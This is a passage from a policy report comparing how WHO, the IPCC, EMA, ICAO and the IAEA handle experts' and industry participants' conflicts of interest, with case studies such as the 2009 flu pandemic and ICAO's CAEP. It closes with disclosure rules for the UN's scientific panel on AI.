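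The question on investments covers only current ones, so it would not cover shares that an expert's husband sold last week. A catch-all question about anything else that might affect her objectivity could still cover them, but she would have to think to mention them.

Some questions on the form are not about money. An expert must say whether, in the past three years, she has given expert testimony on the subject for a company or other organisation, or held a post in which she defended a position on it. She must also declare any link to the tobacco industry in the past four years, whatever the meeting is about. A version for vaccine advisers, WHO (2020), covers intellectual as well as financial interests. Other bodies have adopted the form, including a group on AI for health at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

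If an expert leaves out an amount, WHO assumes that the interest is significant. If she cannot give details, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, she must still say that a conflict may exist, and WHO may then exclude her. Staff compare the form with her CV, search the internet and look at forms she has filed before. The only penalty listed on the form for an incomplete answer is that WHO may decide not to appoint her again.

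### How WHO judges the answers

An officer in the technical unit running the meeting first reads the expert's declaration form. Under WHO's staff guidelines, an interest is insignificant if it has little to do with the subject, is trivial in size, or ended long enough ago that it is unlikely to affect the expert's judgment. If the officer finds no significant interest, the officer notes this in writing and invites the expert.

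Otherwise the officer meets the unit's director or coordinator and technical staff. They consider whether the interest is worth more than $5,000, whether the money went to the expert or to her department, what position she holds there, and how closely the company's business relates to the meeting. They then weigh how much the interest could be expected to influence her against the measures available to protect the decision, taking into account whether another expert could do the job. The guidelines suggest asking whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would think the work was tainted.

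The unit has three options. It can let her take part fully, with her interest disclosed, which would probably be enough if the old consulting fee were her only interest. It can exclude her from part of the meeting or from the decision. She might present her research on the vaccine, for example, and then leave while the others discuss what to recommend. Or it can exclude her altogether, after consulting a senior official. The guidelines recommend this where a partial role would have little value, which may be the case here because the whole guideline is about one company's vaccine. Even if her husband sold his shares, the laboratory would still have its grant.

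The WHO unit that wants an expert's help also decides how to handle her declared interests, as with WHO's screening of organisations. The unit must consult WHO's compliance and ethics office only in certain cases, such as when it cannot decide what to do.

The committee's chair should have no real or perceived conflict of interest, and the unit should aim for a committee in which most members have none. If it cannot find enough such members, it should ask the ethics office for advice, but it may still go ahead.

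### What WHO publishes

The completed form stays confidential. If WHO admits the virologist despite a significant interest, the chair should read out a summary at the start of the meeting, and the final report must include it. The summary may use general descriptions such as "significant shareholding" instead of exact sums. The Director-General can also release the form's contents if someone later questions the work's objectivity.

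WHO should publish the names and short biographies of members of committees that help set norms before the first meeting, and give the public at least two weeks to comment. A journalist or a rival scientist could then report a tie that a member had failed to declare. But the biographies need not list the interests members declared, so people commenting have to guess which ties WHO already knows about.

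WHO's *Declarations of interests*, an annex to one of its guidelines, is a table of experts' names with entries such as "No interests declared". Readers cannot check these entries against the experts' declaration forms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) examined WHO guidelines published from 2007 onwards and concluded in their title that the reporting of such declarations "can be further improved". When the campaign group KEI posted extracts from an earlier version of the rules in *WHO Conflict of Interest Guidelines*, it noted that the rules were apparently not on WHO's public website.

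### The IPCC's confidential forms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer authors assess climate research for governments, publishes even less. Under the conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024), the scientists elected to lead a working group must evaluate each author's disclosure form before the author starts work. A separate committee handles disclosures from the panel's leaders, cases referred by the working groups, and authors' requests for a review. Most of its members are elected IPCC leaders, and two are legal experts from UN agencies. Members judge the cases of close colleagues, though not their own.

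The IPCC's policy has no money threshold and no fixed look-back period. Authors declare current interests that are "significant and relevant", and an interest counts as a conflict only if the author could gain directly and materially from what the report says. The IPCC treats a strongly held opinion as bias, which it handles by choosing authors with different views. WHO is somewhat stricter, because it may require the head of a society that has repeatedly taken a fixed position to declare that as an interest. The IPCC's approach suits a field in which most qualified people have firm opinions, but it works less well if the people choosing the authors share the same opinion.

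An author with a conflict can sell the investment that causes it, withdraw from the relevant discussion or give up the role. In exceptional cases, the committee can keep someone whose contribution is unique, provided the conflict won't harm the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping them. Otherwise the forms remain confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

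The IPCC took this light approach because the group that drafted the policy thought that rules written for salaried staff could put off volunteers, according to a proposal published by the IPCC (2018). A background paper (IPCC, 2018) traces the idea of confidential forms to advice from the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but in 2016 the panel still ordered a revision of the form to make sure that people gave complete information (IPCC, 2016).

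### The European Medicines Agency's graded restrictions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, publishes every expert's declaration and CV on its website. Its staff also have much less discretion than WHO's. Under EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, they look up the restriction in a set of tables, according to the kind of interest, whether it has ended, and the expert's role. These are the main rules for an ordinary committee member with ties to a drug company:

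| Interest | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | No work for EMA | Excluded from that company's medicines |
| Consultancy on a particular medicine | No work for EMA | Excluded from that medicine |
| Shares or other financial interest | No work for EMA | No restriction |
| Running a company's clinical trial | Excluded from that medicine and others for the same condition | Excluded from that medicine |
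| Company grant to the member's institution | No restriction | No restriction |
| Close relative's interest | Excluded from that company's medicines | No restriction |

The rules are stricter for people with more influence. Nobody may chair a committee if they have worked for a drug company, advised one or run a trial for one in the past three years. If a company funds a member's institution, the member may discuss and vote on that company's medicines but may not lead their assessment as rapporteur.

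EMA's rules also cover future jobs, which WHO's guidelines leave out. A member who intends to join a company must tell EMA immediately, even before signing a contract, and can do no work for the agency from that day. The IPCC counts a pending job application as an interest, but not the possibility of applying.

These fixed rules make EMA's decisions more predictable and easier to check, especially as its minutes record who had to stay out of which discussion. But they also produce odd results. A member can sell her shares one day and take part without restriction the next, although a research grant may matter more to her than the shares did. EMA has partly addressed this problem by treating research on a medicine under an agreement with a company as a direct interest, which bars her from committee work.

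### The 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO's own system for declaring interests failed publicly after WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic on 11 June 2009. The declaration triggered vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance, and the virus proved milder than many experts had expected. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision.

*WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, examined guidelines that WHO had published in 2004. The guidelines told countries considering antiviral drugs for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden wrote the section on antivirals while Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other sections, had declared in medical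 journals that they had received payments from Roche and its rival GlaxoSmithKline. WHO disclosed none of these ties in the guidelines.

The experts do not seem to have hidden their industry ties. Hayden said that participants had filled in declaration forms for the 2002 meeting that led to the guidelines, while Monto and Nicholson replied only that WHO requires such forms. The BMJ editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* noted that most of the experts were open about these ties elsewhere. WHO refused to release the forms, so the clearest fault was that it did not publish them.

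WHO's action on the forms also looks weak. Its 2003 rules recommended that people stay out of work affected by their interests, yet Hayden wrote the advice on the class of drug that Roche was selling. Without the forms, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at WHO considered excluding him.

A separate problem was that WHO kept secret the names of the Emergency Committee members who advised it during the pandemic, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. It published their names and interests only on 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists ties for five members and an adviser. Monto had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each. Three members worked in public laboratories that received industry money. Another member advised the airlines' trade association, whose members probably wanted less alarm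 about the virus.

WHO decided that none of these interests justified even partial exclusion. The decision may have been right, but the published figures are too vague to confirm it. WHO's guidelines on declarations now describe more than $5,000 a year from one company as "significant", and Monto's fees could have been above or below that.

A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, examined the affair the following year. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), criticised WHO for failing to manage the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts promptly and for lacking robust and open procedures. But after interviewing staff, advisers and companies and reading internal documents, the review committee found no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also found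 that WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that WHO rushed the declaration to enrich vaccine makers.

The review also had a conflict-of-interest problem. Cohen and Carter counted 13 of its 29 original members on the roster from which WHO picks emergency committees. One was the Emergency Committee's chair, who later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it. Still, the critics had produced no direct evidence of influence. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, said commercial interests had never entered her decision-making, as Mara reported in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (2010). Her denial was much harder to believe because her advisers' names were secret.

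The reviewers recommended that WHO publish experts' relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them, let the public comment during a probationary period, set clear standards for disqualification and appoint an ethics officer. WHO now publishes experts' biographies in advance, which only partly meets these recommendations.

### The withdrawn opioid guidelines

In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published *Corrupting Influence*, a report arguing that the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma had shaped two WHO guidelines on opioid painkillers through organisations and people it funded. One guideline, from 2011, covered national drug-control policies, and the other, from 2012, covered persistent pain in children. WHO withdrew both later that year. It said it was withdrawing the 2011 guideline because of new scientific evidence, and added that the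 withdrawal would also address the concerns about experts' conflicts of interest.

The failure here is harder to identify than in the pandemic case, because WHO's explanation did not establish whether experts had concealed their ties or had declared them and taken part anyway. Much of the alleged influence ran through professional groups that took industry money. A personal declaration can easily miss this, since an expert may receive nothing from a company herself but belong to a society that depends on it. WHO's response was the most visible weakness, since both guidelines stayed in force for years and WHO acted only after outsiders complained.

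### Whether disclosure reduces bias

WHO's guidelines assume that disclosing a conflict helps because the other experts will treat the person's advice more critically. Experiments only partly support this assumption.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

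Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' average guesses, in the same order, were roughly $14, $17 and $18. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

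The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate more once they had given a warning, or may have raised their figures because they expected the estimators to discount them. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same team, reported similar effects with estimates of house prices.

The experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) were more encouraging. They let advisers turn down a conflict of interest, and more advisers did so when they knew they would have to disclose it. Their advice also improved. This suggests that disclosure works best before an appointment, when a scientist can still refuse a company's fee in order to remain eligible.

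Studies of professional readers have produced mixed results. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent US doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that industry had paid for the trial, but they marked down rigorous trials as well as poor ones. John and colleagues (2019) ran a test on 1,480 manuscripts submitted to a medical journal. Some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and others did not, and the two groups gave almost identical ratings.

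None of these experiments reproduces a WHO committee, whose members know one another, can challenge doubtful claims and have reputations to protect. A disclosed conflict may therefore do less damage there than among anonymous students. But the journal's reviewers were also experts, and a statement about conflicts barely changed their judgement. A summary read out at the start of a meeting could have just as little effect, which is a good reason to keep people with serious conflicts out of the decision.

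### Scarce specialists and the witness option

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can mean losing valuable knowledge, because companies often hire the best specialists. Nicholson told Cohen and Carter that companies and people with conflicts have some of the most relevant expertise, and that excluding them could deprive WHO of important new information. The patients' federation EFA (2025) fears that the stricter EMA rules will cause the agency to lose patient representatives, who are few, because they have also advised drug companies on what patients need. In Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*, EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation, also warned of "significant workforce challenges".

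EFPIA's members would benefit from looser rules, and Nicholson had taken company money himself, but strict rules do cause a problem in small fields. If only six people have studied a rare disease and the one company developing a treatment has funded all of them, a strict rule would leave the committee with nobody who knows the disease well.

One option is to consult experts with industry ties without letting them write the text. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, proposed this to Cohen and Carter, calling for a "firewall" between them and any committee that makes decisions. Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that where expert judgement influences policy, "revealing is not enough".

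EMA has formalised this idea in the role of "expert witness", which allows someone whose interests would normally rule them out to give written or oral evidence. The witness is not a member of the committee and takes no part in its discussions or conclusions. When a committee is assessing a particular medicine, the witness attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company may also ask questions. WHO can similarly hear an expert and then exclude them from the decision. The IPCC's exception for unique contributors goes further by letting an author with a conflict of interest continue to contribute to the report.

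The witness role is the better choice for most conflicts of interest. Like the tobacco treaty's guidelines, it separates supplying facts from deciding what to do with them, so the witness cannot weaken the wording during drafting or trade concessions.

A witness can still mislead by choosing which studies to mention, and may be the only person present who knows what was left out. The committee therefore needs members who can question the evidence even if they could not have produced it. Specialists in neighbouring fields, statisticians and recently retired researchers can often do this, although a retired researcher may also have recent company ties to declare. If a body can't find such people, it may copy the witness's account into its text, in which case the firewall will have achieved very little.

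## How ICAO and the IAEA treat industry participants

At the aviation agency ICAO, industry experts supply evidence and also sit in the groups that turn it into draft standards. At the nuclear agency IAEA, governments choose the committee members and may consult their own nuclear companies first. Both agencies write standards for industries that many governments want to keep, and neither treats its industry as an opponent, as the tobacco treaty does.

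### Government representatives at the IAEA

Five committees of senior representatives review the IAEA's safety standards on nuclear safety, radiation, transport, waste and emergency preparedness. The *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* allow each member state to nominate one person and an alternate to each committee. A deputy director general then appoints the nominees, and the terms list no grounds for rejecting one.

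A seat on the committees is valuable because they approve each standard three times: as a proposal, as a draft before member states comment on it, and as a final text before it is endorsed for publication.

Members should consult people in their own countries, coordinate "the input of national stakeholders" and present a "national view". In a country with nuclear power, the stakeholders presumably include the companies that run the reactors. A member can therefore put forward an operator's opinion under these rules, and the other members may not know its source. Members may also bring experts, and the terms do not restrict who employs them.

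International organisations and nongovernmental bodies can attend as observers, permanently or for a particular meeting. The IAEA considers them case by case under "established strategies and processes", which the terms do not describe. This gives the agency more freedom than WHO has under FENSA's screening procedure, but an outsider can't learn from the terms alone why one organisation is admitted and another is not.

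Whoever sends a participant normally pays the costs, although the deputy director general can make exceptions. This gives a company little opportunity to win goodwill by paying for others to attend. It also favours those with money, because each committee normally meets twice a year for up to five working days. Under the terms, a state that doesn't want to send anyone can name a "corresponding member", who receives the papers and comments in writing, but a small campaign group cannot.

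The terms do not require members or observers to declare their interests or to withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict. The IAEA may have such rules elsewhere, such as in its staff rules, its policy on observers or the terms of its separate Commission on Safety Standards. A declaration would serve a different purpose here than at WHO, which expects its experts to be impartial. Nobody expects impartiality from someone presenting a national view, but it would still help the other members to know that a country's representative works for an electricity company.

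### Where industry sits at ICAO

ICAO's strictest conflict-of-interest rule applies to its Council, which adopts the standards. Article 50(c) of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty of 1944, bars a state's representative on the Council from being "actively associated with the operation of an international air service" or having a financial interest in one. The Council grew from 36 to 40 members in November 2026, according to Gibertini (2026) in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*.

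The tobacco conference has never managed to agree on such a firm restriction on whom governments may send. But Article 50(c) covers only airlines, so an employee of an engine manufacturer or an oil company could apparently represent a state on the Council without breaking it.

Most technical standards reach the Council through the Air Navigation Commission. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, states nominate the commission's members and the Council appoints them, but they do not represent any state. The commission has 19 members, and a 2016 amendment provides for 21. IFATCA says the commission also invites eight industry members to its meetings. They can therefore comment on drafts regularly, although they are not commissioners.

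ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission (Doc 7984)* (2024) sets the rules for the commission's panels, which do much of the drafting. A single-user digital copy costs $30, which is not much, but the rules for drafting worldwide safety standards ought to be free.

ICAO's panels on air transport and aviation security have a separate rulebook, the *Directives for Panels of the Air Transport Committee* (2021). According to its foreword, the directives are broad because panels should work as informally as practicable, and they will help states choose a member and give "instructions on related duties". International organisations can also nominate people. None of the 16 chapter headings mentions conflicts of interest, though a rule on them could appear in another chapter, such as the one on membership.

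It matters whether a panel member speaks for the body that nominated them or as an independent expert. When a manufacturers' association sends an engineer to argue its case, the other members know to be sceptical. They are likely to trust the same engineer more if she sits as an independent expert, so they need to know who employs her.

### The environmental committee

Industry's role is easiest to see in the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), which prepares ICAO's standards on aircraft noise and emissions. In September 2025, ICAO listed 34 states as CAEP members, and five states and 15 organisations as observers. Nine of the organisations were nongovernmental, and seven of those represented businesses: airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers, business aviation, air traffic services, oil companies and biofuel producers. The other two were the pilots' federation and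 the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA), which represents environmental groups. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022) found the same ratio of seven industry groups to one environmental group.

Observers take part in CAEP's work but not in its final decisions, according to *Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection* (Lunter and Dickson, 2025). Michael Lunter chaired the committee from 2023 to 2025, and Neil Dickson was its secretary. They write that members and observers nominate the more than 1,200 experts who contribute to the working groups. A trade association with observer status can therefore nominate its own people to the groups that do the analysis, even though it has no part in the final decisions.

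In February 2025 CAEP recommended tightening carbon dioxide emissions limits by 10% for large aircraft and 3% for small ones. The new limits would apply from the end of 2031 to new aircraft types and from 2035 to models already in production. CAEP had compared 32 scenarios for noise and emissions, judging each by technical feasibility, economic reasonableness and environmental benefit.

The manufacturers hold much of the information needed for the first two of those tests. If one objects that a 15% cut is not feasible, it may be right, or it may be protecting an aircraft it hopes to keep selling.

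### What stays confidential

CAEP's discussions stay private until the Council approves the results and decides what to publish. *Public participation and access to information at the International Civil Aviation Organisation* (2019), by the environmental coalition ICSA, describes the restrictions in more detail. Observers in the technical working groups had to sign non-disclosure agreements that exposed them to unlimited financial liability. States received draft standards for comment, but ICAO did not publish the drafts or the replies. CAEP's directives were not public either.

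The Council's committees are supposed to meet in public by default. According to ICSA, the general rules call for closed meetings only on aviation security, salaries, disputes between states, and matters that could endanger representatives if they became public. But each committee sets its own working methods, and CAEP chose to meet in private. In January 2016 it refused to admit a delegation from the European Parliament.

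ICSA was campaigning for more access, so it had a reason to emphasise the worst rules. But it is also bound by the rules, so it is a good source on what they are. The threat of unlimited liability is probably more serious for a small campaign group than for a manufacturer with its own lawyers.

ICAO published its report on the February 2025 meeting in September, only 11 days before the ICAO Assembly. The report listed attendees but not their companies, and it anonymized their contributions, so readers could not tell which company or government had opposed a stricter limit.

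Other UN bodies operate with less secrecy. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) points out that delegates at the IMO, the UN shipping agency, do not sign non-disclosure agreements, and that those who submit papers to its environment committee can choose to publish them. The IMO also regulates engines, so technical content alone does not explain CAEP's secrecy.

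### InfluenceMap's count

On 19 September 2025, InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate policy, published figures on the February meeting in *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude*. Corporate representatives made up 34% of delegates, and industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones 14 to 1. Eight people on national delegations worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies.

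The Guardian's article about the findings, reposted by e-mc2.gr as *Revealed*, reports that trade associations sent 72 delegates and environmental groups sent five, which gives the ratio of 14 to one. Counting the eight company employees on national delegations would raise the ratio to 16 to one. The 34% figure appears to include them. The aircraft manufacturers' association sent 41 people, more than any government.

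The percentages imply a total of about 232 delegates, but Lunter and Dickson put attendance at more than 286. InfluenceMap may have left out some participants, such as ICAO's own staff. If all 286 were included, the corporate share would be about 28%.

ICAO's attendance list does not name companies, so InfluenceMap searched for the registered delegates on LinkedIn. It also found industry employees in CAEP's working groups this way. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some delegates have none, so the figure of eight could be too high or too low. Outsiders have few other ways to identify delegates' employers while ICAO does not publish them.

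InfluenceMap also presents the ratio as part of a trend, from seven to one in 2019 to 10 to one in 2022 and 14 to one in 2025. This is somewhat misleading, because industry sent fewer people in 2025 than in 2022. According to a Guardian article from February 2025, 125 of the 439 delegates in 2022 came from industry. At least 16 of these sat on national delegations, which leaves about 109 from trade associations, compared with 72 in 2025. The ratio rose because the number of environmental delegates fell even faster, from 11 to five.

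Industry's share of the meeting rose from 29% to 34% as the event shrank. InfluenceMap puts the average over four meetings at about 31%, so the 2025 share is only slightly above normal. These figures are better evidence of a long-standing imbalance than of a recent surge.

InfluenceMap concludes that industry has "captured" ICAO's climate policy. Its main example is ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, CORSIA, under which airlines buy credits to compensate for some of their emissions. The airline association IATA appears to have proposed and helped develop the scheme, then campaigned successfully to weaken it. ICAO has also urged delegates to raise concerns about environmental taxes on aviation, which IATA has long opposed.

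This shows that ICAO's positions match the airlines' on some important questions, but it is weaker evidence that the airlines caused those positions. A government that owns an airline or relies on tourism has its own reasons to dislike a tax on flying. CAEP keeps confidential the papers and debates that might show which explanation is right.

### ICAO's replies

ICAO first answered the criticism in October 2022, after InfluenceMap's earlier report. Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that only countries make decisions, while observers provide technical expertise. ICAO said non-disclosure agreements were "not unusual" in standard-setting because people needed to discuss privileged technical information freely. It also said that nobody tells it whether a national representative works for a company.

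ICAO did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment in February 2025. In September 2025 it told the newspaper it had been committed to increasing transparency since 2022. A spokesperson said the Council's and Assembly's reviews and decisions were "fully open and broadcast to all", and repeated that technical standards need detailed and sometimes commercially sensitive input from industry.

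These replies are reasonable but incomplete. The broadcasts show the Council and Assembly considering recommendations that CAEP has already negotiated in private. ICAO also cannot be sure that its division between countries and observers holds in practice if it does not know whom national representatives work for.

### What ICAO asks of governments

ICAO addresses conflicts of interest in national aviation authorities in detail. In 2016 its Assembly adopted Resolution A39-8, which urges states to consider setting up a formal legal framework to detect and manage such conflicts. ICAO's *Consideration of Other Items on the General Work Programme* (2018) collects the relevant provisions from its standards and manuals.

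Like WHO's, the definition covers perceived as well as actual conflicts, and organisations as well as individuals. Its examples include officials with a financial stake in a company they regulate, people who move between the regulator and the industry, regulatory work done by staff seconded from a company, and lobbying of rule-making bodies on behalf of the companies those bodies regulate.

Some of the provisions are binding standards. States must give safety inspectors guidance on avoiding actual or perceived conflicts of interest, and must keep the people who check the quality of aviation security independent of those who carry it out. Much of the rest is advice in manuals. For example, where a government both runs and regulates an airline or airport, the regulator should treat it as if it were private.

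The advice is stricter for accident investigations than for routine inspections. Investigators should be independent of the national aviation authority, because the authority's own mistakes may have contributed to the crash. They should also avoid testing damaged parts in the manufacturer's laboratory where possible. If only the manufacturer has the right equipment, an investigator should supervise the work so that the company is not left alone with the evidence.

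ICAO lets an aviation authority without enough inspectors borrow experienced staff from an airline, provided the authority has a documented plan for dealing with conflicts of interest. WHO would not accept this compromise, but a small country may otherwise have no qualified inspector. In its manual, ICAO acknowledges that the authority may be unable to keep a borrowed inspector from inspecting her own airline, and tells the authority to supervise her.

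By 2018 ICAO had done little beyond compiling these provisions. The same paper warned that other work under the resolution might not go ahead immediately, because ICAO still had to find money to fund it.

### Does ICAO follow its own advice?

ICAO has conflict-of-interest rules for some roles. Article 50(c) of the Chicago Convention covers the Council, and ICAO's code of conduct requires the auditors who check states' aviation security to disclose any conflict. ICAO also told Eco-Business in 2022 that it had a "robust" procedure for reporting and investigating concerns about its staff's neutrality.

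Two expert groups that work on CORSIA also have explicit rules. One recommends which carbon credits airlines may use. Under ICAO's *Terms of Reference (TOR) for the Technical Advisory Body (TAB)*, the group's members should have no financial or commercial interest in anything that would benefit from their appointment, and they must support this with a personal declaration when a state nominates them. ICAO also publishes the applications it receives, except for confidential business material, and invites public comment.

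The other group, which is part of CAEP, evaluates organisations that certify aviation fuels as sustainable. ICAO's *Terms of Reference for the CAEP Sustainability Certification Schemes Evaluation Group (SCSEG)* (2025) requires nominees to declare potential conflicts, and the CAEP member proposing a nominee must confirm that the nominee has done so. Examples of what to avoid include employment by a certification scheme, or by a company in the fuel supply chain that would gain from the appointment. If a serious concern arises later, the group's chairs may take it to CAEP.

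These rules have gaps. The terms do not require ICAO to publish the declarations, and governments have little incentive to question the declarations of people they nominate. CAEP's observers, seven of which represent business, also get 30 days to comment on the fuel group's reports before the Council sees them.

ICAO probably treats these two groups more strictly because they judge individual applicants, and a member who works for an applicant would be judging their own employer. A general emissions limit applies to all manufacturers, so no single company gains in quite the same way. But manufacturers as a group still gain from a lenient limit, and a manufacturer whose aircraft already meet the limit gains an advantage over a rival whose aircraft do not.

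ICAO already requires state-nominated experts in two technical fields to declare commercial ties, which also weakens its explanation that nobody tells it who employs national representatives. It could ask the same of everyone on CAEP and its working groups, even if it still allowed company employees to take part.

A declaration of current interests would not cover someone who later takes a job in the industry. According to the February 2025 article reposted by e-mc2.gr, CAEP's 2022 report listed a US aviation official as a vice-chair for the next meeting, and he had since become a vice-president of an American airline association. Lunter and Dickson name two other people as vice-chairs for that cycle, so he does not seem to have held both positions when it ended. His move is still an example of the "revolving door" that ICAO tells national authorities to watch for.

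### Sponsors and partners

ICAO also has institutional conflicts of interest, because it accepts support from companies affected by its rules. In October 2024, ExxonMobil, Shell Aviation, Airbus and IATA sponsored an ICAO event on reducing aviation emissions, according to the same article. The year before, the sponsors of an event on alternative fuels included Boeing and the Emirati oil company Adnoc.

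WHO also lets companies contribute to a meeting's general costs, but it bars company money from any work on norms. ICAO's event on alternative fuels was close to its rule-making, since CAEP helps decide which fuels count towards airlines' obligations under CORSIA.

A newer partnership raises a similar question. IATA's *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (October 2026) announced that ICAO had joined an alliance supporting the supply of carbon credits that airlines can use under CORSIA. Airlines want plenty of credits, and ICAO has a legitimate reason to help because a shortage could undermine the scheme. However, ICAO's Council also decides which credits are good enough to count, and it may find it harder to reject a large batch of doubtful ones now that ICAO has publicly committed to increasing supply.

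### State control and technical need

ICAO defends industry participation by arguing that industry has knowledge the standards need and that states take the decisions. Together, these arguments make a good case against excluding industry from either agency.

The argument from technical need is stronger. Aircraft engines raise the same difficulty at ICAO as ships' engines do at the IMO, and a nuclear committee could also set unworkable standards if nobody who had run a reactor advised it. The conflict of interest can also be reconciled, unlike in tobacco, because cleaner aircraft can still be sold and safer reactors can still produce electricity.

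Companies' interests match the public's more closely on some subjects than on others. Airlines lose passengers and money when aircraft crash, so they and the public want much the same thing when setting the safe distance between two aircraft. Much of the harm from noise and emissions falls on people who live near airports or will live in a warmer climate, so the case for relaxed conflict-of-interest rules is weaker in CAEP than in a panel on air traffic control. Nuclear safety is in between, because an accident can ruin an operator but an expensive upgrade cuts into this year's profits.

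State control gives only limited protection against conflicts of interest. A government may own the national airline or the reactors, and ICAO's guidance lists state ownership of operators as a source of conflicts of interest. Governments also consult companies before meetings. In November 2025, experts from European states met industry representatives in Brussels to hear their priorities for CAEP's next cycle, according to the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2025). Such consultation is normal and often useful, but it means a state's vote is an independent check only if the state has people who can question what the companies tell it.

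Neither argument justifies hiding who works for whom. An engineer's knowledge is just as useful when the attendance list names her employer. Commercial secrets can justify closing the discussion of a particular engine, but not every discussion. One CAEP delegate told the Guardian in February 2025 that secrecy should not be "a general rule that governs everything". In 2022 the United States called for more transparency and noted that other UN bodies publish the papers for decision meetings in advance.

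Some governments may resist requests for more information about their delegates, as they did at the tobacco conference, and companies may share less data if they expect it to become public. ICAO could reduce the risk of losing data by publishing participants' employers while keeping the companies' data confidential. InfluenceMap reports that some CAEP members proposed a temporary group on governance at the 2025 meeting, so CAEP may be willing to consider changes.

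### The four bodies compared

WHO and the tobacco treaty (FCTC) have the more detailed rules for outside organisations. ICAO has the firmest rule on whom a government may appoint, but that rule applies only to its Council. The last column covers the IAEA's safety standards committees, not the whole agency.

| Safeguard | WHO | FCTC | ICAO | IAEA committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry organisations | Screens each engagement; bars the tobacco and arms industries | Refuses observers with tobacco money or ties | Admits trade associations to CAEP as observers | Considers observers case by case |
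| Government delegates | No declaration of interests at the Health Assembly | Government vouches for its choice; personal declaration optional | No airline interests on the Council; no information on CAEP delegates' employers, according to ICAO in 2022 | Governments nominate; terms require no declaration |
| Individual experts | Must declare interests; WHO can exclude them | Bureau members must declare interests | Must declare interests in two CORSIA groups | Terms require no declaration |
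| Industry money | None for normative work | Governments should refuse tobacco industry gifts | Companies have sponsored events | Participants' senders normally pay their costs |
| Openness | Names members of norm-setting committees in advance | Press can attend public sessions but has no right to attend restricted ones | CAEP closed; Council and Assembly decisions broadcast, according to ICAO in 2025 | Member states can comment on drafts |

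## Conflict-of-interest rules in present AI bodies

No intergovernmental body yet writes detailed safety rules for advanced AI, as ICAO does for aircraft. Existing AI bodies mostly assess research, advise regulators or test models. The main exception is a European committee that writes technical standards, and many of its members come from companies. The harm a conflict of interest can do depends on what the body does. Governments can ignore a biased scientific assessment, though it may mislead many of them at once. Biased advice to a regulator could spare one company a legal duty, and a loophole in a standard could benefit a whole industry for years.

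### What the UN panel's members must disclose

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They present an annual report to governments at a UN conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel advises but does not set rules, and its report must not prescribe policy.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). When nominated, candidates must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must continue to disclose conflicts after they join.

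The duty is broad, but the resolution sets no minimum amount or look-back period for disclosures, and it does not specify who judges them or when a member must withdraw. Members must disclose "conflicts", whereas WHO's form covers jobs, grants and shares. A researcher who owns shares in a chipmaker but sincerely believes they don't affect her could therefore leave them out. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

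Governments left these gaps partly because they could not agree. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely supported protecting the panel from big technology companies but disagreed about how much say they themselves should have. They settled for a vague resolution, so the panel has had to write its own procedures.

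### Choosing the 40 members

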